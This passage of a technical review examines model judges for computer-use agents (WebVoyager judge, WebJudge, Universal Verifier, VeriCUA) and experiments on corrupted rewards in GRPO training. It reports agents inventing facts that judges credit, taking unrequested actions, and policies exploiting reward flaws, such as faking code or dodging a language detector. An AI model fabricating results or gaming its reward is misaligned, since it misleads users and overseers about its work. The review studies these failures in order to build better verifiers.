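If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of runs. The disagreement rates of 11.6% on the phone runs and 10.7% on the web runs both give an e of about 6%. A perfect judge scored against one such annotator would therefore appear to have accuracy and precision of about 94%.

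Label errors therefore can't explain why web judges stay below 70% precision. They matter more for the best phone judge, whose 90.9% accuracy is not far below a single annotator's. The phone labels should be better than one person's, because two to four people labelled each run and discussed their disagreements. But if annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

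On the desktop tasks, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report agreement (kappa) of 0.987 on which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.940 on completion, 0.869 on progress, and 0.847 on whether the subgoal was possible. The judge was also weakest on progress and on whether the subgoal was possible. Both questions can be ambiguous, since a code change can add a feature while introducing a bug, and a menu option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. Ambiguity explains only part of the judge's difficulty, because a second person scored about 30 points higher than the judge on whether a subgoal was possible.

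## A judge rebuilt to make fewer false positives

In April 2026, Microsoft and Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, released a judge called the Universal Verifier. It accepts far fewer failed runs than earlier judges. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains its design and compares it with two older judges that researchers still use.

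### The two older judges

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these judges to evaluate its web agent, also called WebVoyager. GPT-4V received the task, the agent's final answer and its screenshots, and gave a verdict in a single call. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched people's on 75.3% of runs when it was given only the last screenshot, and on 85.3% when it was given all of them.

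The prompt tells the judge to trust a screenshot over an answer that contradicts it, but to believe anything in the answer that no screenshot shows. An agent can therefore invent a price and get credit for it, as long as it never opened the page with the real price.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that false statements in final answers were a main cause of this judge's false positives. In one example, an agent had to find cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and presented cars in Wisconsin and California. The paper's own judge, WebJudge, ignores the final answer. It lists the task's requirements, scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and bases its verdict on the agent's actions and the screenshots that scored at least 3. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge.

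On Lù and colleagues' web runs, WebJudge had a precision of 82%, well above that of the earlier model judges. However, it accepted only 48% of the successful runs, and the tasks' own scripts did slightly better on both measures.

Both judges remain in use. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) used the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o and reports that its verdicts hardly changed when repeated. This suggests little random error, but the judge could still make the same mistakes each time. *StructAgent* (2026) used a judge modelled on WebJudge, which made 7 false positives and 14 false negatives on 150 labelled runs. The published false positive figure of 4.7% is a share of all 150 runs. If half the runs had failed, the judge would have passed 9.3% of the failed runs.

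### One task, step by step

One of the Universal Verifier's test tasks was to buy, on Amazon, the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health.

**Writing the criteria.** A model reads the task, but not the run, and writes a list of criteria with points for each. Here the agent had to identify the recommended face wash, find it on Amazon, and proceed with the purchase up to the "critical point", beyond which it would need the user's permission. So the criteria did not require the agent to pay, although the user had asked it to buy the product.

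In early versions, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored the run. The model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done, or that the run showed the agent could satisfy. Hiding the run from the model while it writes the criteria removes this source of false positives. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) uses an information barrier for a similar purpose when models write automatic checks for training tasks.

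Models also invent criteria. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of the judge required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent scored 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without the invented criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

The verifier also avoids penalising an agent several times for a single mistake. One agent had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the one with the longest surname. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducts points for the wrong choice, but not for reporting Timberlake's net worth, which was a reasonable step given that choice.

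Invented criteria and repeated penalties both make a judge too harsh, so fixing them lets the verifier be strict about evidence without rejecting most of the good runs. These fixes don't reduce false positives directly. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development.

Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. A user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, if one existed. The verifier adds up points only over the set A of criteria that apply:

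conduct score = Σ_A points earned / Σ_A points available.

The agent earned 9 of 9 points for the search and 1 of 4 for the seat price, for a score of 10/13. If there had been no flight, the seat price would have been excluded from both the points earned and the points possible, and the score would have been 9/9.

**Scoring the screenshots.** The face-wash run had 14 screenshots, and a model scored each one for relevance to each criterion, on a scale up to 10. The ninth and tenth screenshots scored 9 and 10 for identifying the product. The last one scored 0 for that criterion but 10 for the purchase. The verifier keeps a few of the highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion and breaks ties in favour of later ones, since they show the more recent state. A judge that saw only the end of this run would have had no evidence about which face wash the magazines recommended.

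The verifier scores the run twice, first from the text of the agent's actions alone and then with the selected screenshots. Differences between the two passes can expose false statements. In the face-wash run, the agent lost a point for writing the brand "Cardon" as "Caron". In a more serious case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

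The verifier's rules for evidence reverse the weak rule in the WebVoyager prompt. If an agent states a price that appears in no screenshot, the verifier treats the price as fabricated. It also penalises an agent that names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions.

**Looking for side effects.** Criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do wrong, so another call checks for actions the user didn't request. One user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent added the sensor to the shopping cart.

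The judge gives two verdicts. The conduct score measures how well the agent worked, and a score of at least 0.8 is a pass. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that meets a login wall and reports it clearly can get full marks for conduct but fails on outcome. An agent that causes an unrequested side effect usually fails on outcome but loses only some marks for conduct. Trivial faults, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, shouldn't affect the outcome verdict.

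All these steps make the verifier use far more model calls than the WebVoyager judge, which makes one. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, 47 of them to score the screenshots.

### Fewer false positives, more missed successes

Rosset and colleagues tested the judges on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs. Annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people per run. The table shows the errors in the outcome verdicts.

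| Judge | Model | False positive rate, 140 runs | False negative rate, 140 runs | False positive rate, 106 runs | False negative rate, 106 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

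The verifier's false positive rates of 1% and 8% are much lower than those of the older judges, but it rejects almost a third of successful runs.

The 1% false positive rate is probably too low. The published rates imply that about 59 of the 140 runs were failures, so the verifier accepted at most one or two of them. Even with no errors in 59 failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The first author also used these runs to measure progress over 32 rounds of development, so the verifier's instructions were partly fitted to them.

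The published rates imply that the agent succeeded on only 17 of the 106 runs. The verifier accepted about 12 of those successes and 7 of the 89 failures, so its precision was roughly 62%, still much higher than WebJudge's 30% and the WebVoyager judge's 22%. On the 140 runs, of which 58% succeeded, the verifier's precision was about 99%.

The choice of judge can nearly halve an agent's reported success rate. On the WebVoyager tasks, Fara-7B's rate was 74.6% under the original judge and 37.9% under the verifier. For an agent based on GPT-5, the rates were 90.6% and 71.0%. The true rates probably lie in between, since the verifier misses some successes. If the verifier's error rates from the 140 runs applied here, Fara-7B's true rate would be about 55%. The same correction would put the GPT-5 agent above 100%, so the verifier must miss a smaller share of that agent's successes.

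Browserbase says in *building verifiers for computer use agents* that the verifier is accurate enough to trust as a reward, but Rosset and colleagues did not train an agent on its verdicts.

### How much a stronger model changed

The results only partly support Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come from the verifier's design rather than from its stronger model. Switching the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate from 45% to 10% on one dataset and from 60% to 28% on the other. This closed most of the false positive gap with the Universal Verifier, though the judge also missed more successes.

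Youden's index shows whether the stronger model improved the judge or only made it stricter. The WebVoyager judge improved from 0.31 to 0.46 on the 140 runs and from 0.28 to 0.54 on the 106. WebJudge fell from 0.45 to 0.36 and from 0.48 to 0.45, so the new model mainly made it stricter. The Universal Verifier scored 0.67 and 0.61.

The researchers also ran the Universal Verifier on the 140 runs with weaker models, to compare it more fairly with judges using the same models. With GPT-4o, it accepted 36% of failures and missed 12% of successes, compared with 45% and 24% for the WebVoyager judge. With o4-mini, it accepted 15% and missed 25%, compared with 22% and 33% for WebJudge. The design therefore reduces both kinds of error when the model is the same, but a false positive rate near zero also requires a strong, strict model.

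The newest model isn't necessarily the best choice. With the same criteria, GPT-5.1 missed 14% of successes and accepted 12% of failures, while GPT-5.2 missed 28% of successes and accepted no failures. GPT-5.1 had the higher kappa (0.74 versus 0.68), but GPT-5.2 would select cleaner training data.

The researchers also tried to automate the design work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time when it started with blank prompts. Starting from the expert's finished prompts, it found further improvements. The most useful one gave the final step the criteria score and let the verifier reject a run scoring at least 95% only if it found a specific, serious fault. Part of the measured progress may be luck, since kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when the same prompts were rerun.

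### When annotators read the verifier's reasoning

Annotators labelled the 106 runs in two stages. They first judged each run after seeing the verifier's criteria but not its scores. They then read its verdict and reasoning and could revise their judgment. The comparison with the older judges uses the revised labels.

The published rates for one pass of the verifier imply these counts:

| | Original labels | Revised labels |
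| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes accepted by the verifier | 11 | 11 |
| Successes rejected by the verifier | 18 | 6 |
| Failures accepted by the verifier | 4 | 4 |
| Failures rejected by the verifier | 73 | 85 |
| False negative rate | 62% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The verifier's verdicts are the same in both columns. Its false negative rate fell because 12 runs it had rejected had their labels changed from success to failure. Individual annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure.

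Rosset and colleagues say the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this is true only of the revised labels. Before the revision, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39.

The older judges may look worse than they should, because their outputs had no chance to influence the label revision. If WebJudge accepted all 12 runs whose labels changed, which is the best case for it, its false positive rate against the original labels would be about 31% instead of 40%, still far above the verifier's 5%. But its kappa would be about 0.50, higher than the verifier's. The verifier's advantage in overall agreement might therefore depend on the revision, but its advantage on false positives does not.

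Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. One agent set the right filters to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, and an annotator accepted its choice until the verifier's output showed a cheaper car in the same list. In another run, the agent found the names of some neighbourhood maps but never gave them to the user.

Other changes depended more on the standard of proof. One agent listed the services available at several UPS pick-up points. The annotator first gave credit because the services sounded normal for UPS, then withdrew it because no screenshot showed them. The answer may well have been right, and a user might be satisfied with it, but a developer choosing runs for a model to imitate has good reason to reject those in which the agent guesses.

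The experiment can't show how many annotators found a real mistake and how many deferred to the verifier. The annotators read arguments from only one judge, which rejected 91 of the 106 runs. Giving some of them an argument for the opposite verdict would have helped separate the two effects.

Human labels made without such help are also an unreliable standard. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful, and considered 8 to be failures. In one of these runs, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened an item with a phone screenshot. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) recommends human annotation until someone has validated an automatic judge more rigorously. That is reasonable for comparing agents, but people can miss a wrong number on one of many screens. Microsoft has released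 the labels from both stages, so other researchers can test a judge against either set.

### Checking the application itself

The Universal Verifier can't confirm anything the agent never displayed. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a judge that, like Cui and colleagues', inspects the application after the agent has finished. The judge can read files, databases and settings but can't change them.

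In one phone task, the agent had to record a video but recorded three clips. VeriCUA first identifies the phone's apps and storage locations. It then writes requirements, and its instructions define "one video" as exactly one new video. Next it generates checks, each made up of read operations and a condition that their results must satisfy. Reading the phone's media store revealed the extra clips. A model-written script and a judge that saw the final screenshot had both accepted the run.

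Unlike the Universal Verifier, VeriCUA inspects the result of the run before writing its requirements. This could bring back criteria fitted to what the agent did, so every mandatory requirement must follow from the user's instruction. The inspection only helps to interpret that instruction and find the evidence. A script written without it may check the wrong place, a frequent problem with unfamiliar scientific software. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) had already turned criteria into a separate script for each task, but those scripts checked written answers against web pages.

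VeriCUA marks a requirement as met after one confirmation from stored data, as unmet after two separate checks contradict it, and as unknown otherwise. The agent's own claim of success doesn't count as confirmation. VeriCUA accepts a run if all mandatory requirements are met, rejects it if any is unmet, and abstains in the remaining cases.

Sun and colleagues compared the judges on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), using each benchmark's own scripts as ground truth. All the judges ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Abstentions count as rejections except in the last two rows.

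| | Phone | Desktop | Scientific software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, final screenshot | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False positive rate, generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| False positive rate, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successes not accepted by VeriCUA | 12.1% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Share of runs VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy on decided runs | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

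VeriCUA abstained on most of the successes it failed to accept. On the scientific tasks, the published figures imply that it failed to accept 16 of 40 successes but rejected only about 3 of them. A developer could send the other 13 or so to a person or a second judge, which would be impossible if VeriCUA had simply labelled them "failure".

Abstention also slightly lowers the reported false positive rates, because an abstention on a failed run counts as a correct rejection. With abstentions excluded, VeriCUA accepted about 9% of failed runs on the phone, 17% on the desktop and 8% in the scientific software. The phone figure is based on only three false positives.

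The benchmark scripts cause some of the apparent errors. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on the desktop were successes that the script wrongly rejected. Without those, the false positive rate would be between 5% and 6%. The other judges' rates might fall too, since they may have accepted some of the same runs.

Access to stored data mainly helped VeriCUA reach a decision on more runs. On the phone tasks, a version that could only look at the screen decided 45% of runs and accepted 58% of the successful ones. With access to files and databases, it decided 82% and accepted 88%. Both versions had three false positives. In one run, the agent queued songs in the right order, which VeriCUA confirmed from the player's database. The other two judges rejected that run.

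These error rates aren't directly comparable with the Universal Verifier's, because the tasks, agents and sources of truth all differ. VeriCUA's live checks also need access that isn't available for many tasks. The researchers had full control of the phone emulator, but nobody outside an online shop can query its order database.

VeriCUA can also judge recordings, though its advantage is smaller there. If the recording doesn't show whether a requirement was met, VeriCUA falls back on a verdict from a single call, as it did for 23% of the WebArena runs. On the 1,019 recordings in *OSReward*, it was 87.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%. It used about 350,000 tokens per recording, so a developer might reserve it for runs on which cheaper judges disagree.

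## Rewards corrupted on purpose in code and mathematics

In most of the cases so far, nobody knew exactly how many labels were wrong, and hardly anyone trained a second agent on corrected labels. Researchers can avoid both problems by deliberately corrupting rewards that are almost always correct, as Huang and colleagues did in games. They then know how many errors of each kind they added, and can compare a model trained on the corrupted rewards with one trained on the original rewards.

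Code and mathematics suit these experiments because a program can grade the answers, either by running unit tests (short checks of what the code returns) or by comparing them with an answer key. The policy is a language model that writes one answer per attempt rather than working through a long session, so the results apply only partly to agents.

### From verdicts to updates

Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close variant. The policy π writes a group of G answers, y₁ to y_G, to the same problem x, and the judge gives each answer a reward r_i, here 1 or 0. Researchers call the weight that GRPO then gives an answer its advantage:

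A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The policy's parameters θ change by

η · (1/G) · Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x),

where η is the learning rate. If all G answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

### When wrong answers shrink and when they spread

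Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when the judge's errors are random. Let p be the probability that the policy answers wrongly. The mean reward is then the share of answers that the judge accepts,

q = TPR − J · p,

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates and J is TPR − FPR. The standard deviation of a reward that is either 1 or 0 is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A right answer has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and a wrong one (FPR − q)/σ, so the gap between them is J/σ.

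If a judge accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures, and the policy fails 80% of the time, the mean reward is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Right answers get an average advantage of +1.03 and wrong ones −0.26, a gap of 1.29. With a perfect judge the gap would be 2.5, so the policy learns about half as fast with the imperfect one.

In the limit of large groups and small steps, p changes at the rate

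dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]².

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the update depends on comparing right and wrong answers, and the other because probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to move. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. Wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and replace all the right ones if it is negative. If J is zero, p only drifts at random. A policy that never answers correctly learns nothing from any judge, because p(1 − p) is zero. The formula also implies that random errors slow learning without changing the final result, as long as J stays positive.

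To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python on 10,239 problems, using groups of eight answers and 1,410 training steps. They flipped the unit test results at fixed rates and ran each setting five times. The last column shows how many of 594 other problems the model solved at the first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8% of them.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
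| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one. The result in the last row is worse than the formula predicts, since a J of −0.1 should move the policy more slowly than a J of 0.3 does. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy writes longer answers. The training software cuts these off and gives them no reward, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

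Their theory allows one exception to the claim about the end point. Developers often add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J means lower accuracy at that point, however long training lasts. In practice, a positive J wasn't always enough either. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards.

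### Why the two kinds of error count equally

J equals 1 − FPR − FNR, so raising either the false positive rate or the false negative rate by ten percentage points lowers J by 0.1. Accepting another 10% of the wrong answers raises their average reward by 0.1, and rejecting another 10% of the right answers lowers theirs by 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the difference between the two averages affects the policy, and either error shrinks that difference by 0.1.

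The symmetry holds for J but not for σ, which also affects the speed. In the two rows of the table with a J of 0.3, the model starts out failing 87% of the time. If the judge rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, rewards are rare, so σ is 0.19 and the gap J/σ is 1.6. If it instead accepts all right answers and 70% of wrong ones, σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.7. The difference is smaller with groups of eight, because about 73% of groups in the first case contain no reward. A rough calculation still gives a gap about 25% larger with false negatives, in line with the better result in that row.

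Swapping the two error rates has the same effect on σ as swapping p with 1 − p. For a policy that is usually right, false negatives should therefore do more harm. Rad and colleagues derive that, at the end of training, p falls in proportion to 1/t² if the judge never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. They cite these rates to support their finding that false positives did more harm, but the rates imply the opposite, and the early stage of training explains the finding better.

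Evidence from policies that end up mostly right is mixed. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers. OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% accuracy with correct rewards, 87.4% when half of the wrong answers were rewarded, and 80.0% when half of the right answers were not. Withholding rewards from right answers thus lowered accuracy more than rewarding wrong ones, as the formula would suggest. Qwen3-1.7B showed a small difference in the opposite direction, with 84.1% when rewards were withheld from right answers and 82.2% when wrong answers were rewarded.

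The symmetry also depends on using a method like GRPO that compares rewards within a group. It doesn't hold when developers filter runs for imitation, because a false negative then only loses data. Real judges seldom make both errors equally often. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls a judge one-sided when its rejections are reliable but many of its acceptances are wrong. Public unit tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs, but a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13% of wrong ones. Even if that model accepted every right answer, its J would be at most 0.13. The paper proposes treating rejected answers as proven failures and accepted ones as not yet disproved.

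### A rare error that pays better than a right answer

The theory assumes that a judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In an invented example where this assumption fails (not taken from Rad and colleagues), a judge accepts 90% of right answers. It also accepts every wrong answer of one rare type, which makes up 2% of wrong answers, and 5% of the rest. Its false positive rate is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1, or 6.9%, so J is about 0.83.

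By the usual measures this is an excellent judge. But a right answer earns 0.9 on average, an ordinary wrong one 0.05 and a rare wrong one 1. Rad and colleagues show that for a version of GRPO with a penalty on the size of each change, every kind of answer grows in proportion to the exponential of its advantage. Over a longer period this gives

share after training ∝ share before training × exp(τ × average reward),

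where τ is training time scaled by the learning rate and σ. The table starts with a policy that is right half the time.

| τ | Right | Ordinary errors | Rare error | Accepted by the judge | J at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 48% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 96% | 1% | 3% | 89% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 90% | −0.10 |
| 40 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 80 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 100% | −0.10 |

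Training removes the ordinary errors first. This makes the judge look worse, because a growing share of the remaining errors are of the rare type that it always accepts. Once that type makes up about 89% of the remaining errors, J falls below zero and accuracy starts to decline, while the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising. The sign of J at any moment still shows whether accuracy is rising or falling, but a J measured before training doesn't predict how training ends.

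The rare error takes over only if it earns more than a right answer. It would die out if the judge accepted it only 80% of the time. If the judge accepted every right answer, the two would earn the same and neither would displace the other. False negatives therefore contribute to the takeover by lowering the reward that the error has to beat.

Plain GRPO amplifies rare answers more slowly than this growth rule does, because it reinforces an answer only when the policy writes it. If the rare type disappears from the groups during the early phase, it may never return. On the other hand, the calculation assumes the policy can produce every type of answer at will, whereas a real policy may be unable to get a hard sum right but easily produce a wrong answer that the judge wrongly accepts.

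Egashira and colleagues tested this directly by rewarding every answer that contained a certain word or pattern, whether or not the answer was correct. The table shows the share of sums each model got right on the first attempt after training.

| Error added to the rewards | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
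| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding the word "Certainly" did limited damage because a model can start with it and still do the calculation correctly. Rewarding "python" taught the models a bad way of working as well as a word, because they included it by writing something like a program and then giving an arbitrary number as its result.

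The researchers measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect judge would give answers containing the pattern. They repeated the OLMo experiment with dozens of three-word phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start. Rewarding a phrase led to collapse when the phrase was frequent and had a negative conditional advantage. Rewarding "Reason step by", found in 12.8% of answers, taught the model to repeat the prompt, so its true reward ended at 0.02. When a phrase of this kind was rarer, the model usually came to use it less. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of answers, and the model stopped using it and reached a true reward of 0.89.

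An error that starts at 1% of answers, as in the invented case, may therefore disappear before it can spread. Rewarding the error less often also helps. When "python" earned an undeserved reward 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe another mild case, in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on other problems barely changed. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

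Even extreme false negatives did less harm when the policy could avoid them. Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first almost no answers earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the mathematics. If a judge rejected every answer in some subject, the policy could not avoid the rejections and would learn nothing in that subject.

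These experiments show that J alone cannot predict the result, but they don't provide a formula to replace it. Gupta and Joshi think the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for errors that a policy can exploit under GRPO.

### Flipping a whole group or single attempts

Random errors can also differ in how they are spread within a group of attempts at the same problem. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, sampling 16 attempts per problem. The reward was the share of tests that an attempt passed, with a penalty of −0.25 for an answer without a code block. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result for all 16 attempts together, with a probability that they varied from 5% to 50%. Each time a problem came up, they decided again whether to flip its results.

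The table shows the average reward of Qwen3 8B on 90 other problems near the end of training, scored with the correct tests.

| Groups flipped | Training runs | Reward | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
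| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The losses look small up to 30%, but the intervals are wide. At 20%, the true loss could be nearly three points. The intervals also cover only variation between training runs, not the added uncertainty from the choice of the 90 problems.

Flipping every reward in a group is a mild kind of noise. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens to a group with probability f, an advantage of A becomes (1 − f)A − fA, or (1 − 2f)A, on average. This still has the correct sign when f is below one half, because the flipped groups cancel only part of the training signal from the others.

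Flipping the rewards of individual attempts distorts the comparison within most groups. Suppose 2 of the 16 attempts in each group are right. With correct rewards, the gap in advantage between right and wrong attempts is 3.0. If every reward is flipped in 10% of groups, the average gap falls to 2.4. If each attempt instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, the judge accepts on average about 1.4 wrong attempts and 1.8 right ones per group, and the average gap falls to about 2.1, even though J is 0.8 in both cases.

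Plesner and colleagues compared the structures at a 10% noise rate. Each figure is the best reward during training, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing flipped | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| All results for the group | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All tests of one attempt | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
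| Each result separately | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

The last two rows are 3 to 5 points below the clean result, a larger drop than Qwen's when 30% of groups had all their rewards flipped. The size of the difference is uncertain because most cells have only one or two runs, but its direction is the same for both models. Separate errors are also closer to those a judge makes when it reads attempts one at a time.

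Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with two model judges, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. Training with Qwen3 30B as the judge gave a peak reward of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for correct tests. With Qwen3 4B, the reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The rewards it gave kept rising while the policy's true score fell, which is consistent with reward exploitation. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not establish which behaviour, if any, the policy exploited.

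They also tested 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates to find out which kind of error does more harm, but their design could not show this. For each group of attempts, one random draw decided whether to reject all the correct ones, and another decided whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every attempt got the same reward and the model learned nothing from the group. If both happened, the advantages were reversed. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probability of any of these outcomes. Gupta and Joshi list the paper among those advising developers to put precision first, but its revised version says that the experiment supports no general preference.

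The algebra doesn't fully describe the software, for two reasons. First, the penalty for a missing code block was never flipped, so the policy could learn to write code blocks even at 50% noise. Its best reward at that noise level averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Second, clipping limits how far one update can change the policy. Once an update reaches that limit, it and its reverse are no longer equal and opposite, so opposite errors don't cancel exactly.

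### Wrong answers that stay the same

In the whole-group experiment, each problem came up about 33 times. At a 20% noise rate, the policy received correct rewards about 27 times and reversed rewards about 7 times. Because the errors were redrawn each time, they largely averaged out. Errors from a wrong answer key don't average out, because they repeat. If the answer to a problem is 12 but the key has 15, the policy is always rewarded for 15 and never for 12. The true positive rate on that problem is zero and J is negative there, even if J over the whole dataset is high. A judge that misreads an agent's task every time has the same effect.

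To study errors of this kind, Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, began with a dataset from earlier research that was supposed to contain only wrong answers. It consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the key. Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 20 and found that 8 were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a second model acting as a judge to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems. A final check of 100 found no right answers.

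They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score, averaged over the benchmarks, grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

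These wrong answers were easy to learn because they were the model's own mistakes, which it already tended to produce. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The trained model still solved more problems than the untrained one with a single attempt at each, but it solved fewer with several attempts. Five improved versions of GRPO, including a reward correction that was given the true error rate, did not fix the problem when half the answers were wrong.

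Answer keys filled with random numbers did more damage, leaving the model 7 to 28 points below its starting level. With such keys, a right answer almost never earns a reward, and most rewards probably go to guesses that happen to match the key.

Errors made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) that were wrong. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

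Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time training returned to a problem, while Zhu and Kang kept the same ones, which explains why the titles of their papers seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi give the same explanation. The wrong labels from agents' judges are probably a mixture of both kinds, and those that recur on the same task behave more like Zhu and Kang's.

### Improvement from random rewards

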